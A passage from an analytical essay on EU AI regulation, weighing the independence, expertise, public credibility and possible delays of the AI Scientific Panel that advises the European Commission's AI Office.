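Neither an institute nor an auditor is well placed to criticise the regulator. The British institute is part of a government department, and an auditor examines companies. If the AI Office closed an investigation for political reasons, an auditor would have no reason to object and the staff of an institute might fear for their budget. A council could raise an alert, provided its members are independent of the regulator. The EU has left that independence unclear, because the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page still listed Abate as a member on 5 November, three months after the Commission announced that he was joining the AI Office as its adviser. There is no sign that this has affected the panel's work, but he should at least stay out of any vote on an alert that challenges a decision by the Office.

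A council also offers a range of specialists who would be expensive to employ permanently. The AI Office's technical staff are strongest in cybersecurity. The panel includes Michèle Finck, a law professor, Cassidy Nelson, who works on biological risks, and Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how misinformation spreads. The Office may need each of them for only a few days a year. Part-time members are also less likely to fall behind in their fields, because they spend the rest of the week on their own research.

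Public credibility is the least certain benefit. People may believe a warning from 60 scientists more readily than one from an official whose department wants AI investment, or from an auditor whom the company pays. But they may never hear the warning, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish alerts.

Sceptics can argue that all this adds only delay. The AI Office can already question companies, test models and hire consultants. It must also help run the panel's secretariat, so its staff spend time arranging meetings and checking declarations of interest that they could spend on models. Britain tested Mythos in six days without a council vote. Officials who want to avoid a decision can also say they are waiting for the scientists' advice.

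The staff time the panel requires is a real burden for an office this small. The objection that the panel causes delay is weaker, because the AI Office may act without waiting for it, and nothing the panel has done so far appears to have held up a request to a company. That objection would become stronger if lawmakers required the panel's opinion before certain decisions. They could limit the delay by setting a deadline, such as four weeks, after which the Office could decide without the opinion, and by making an exception for emergencies. For that to work, the Commission would have to pay members for the opinions and give them enough staff to draft one in time. Otherwise the Office could meet the requirement by waiting for an overworked panel to miss its deadline.
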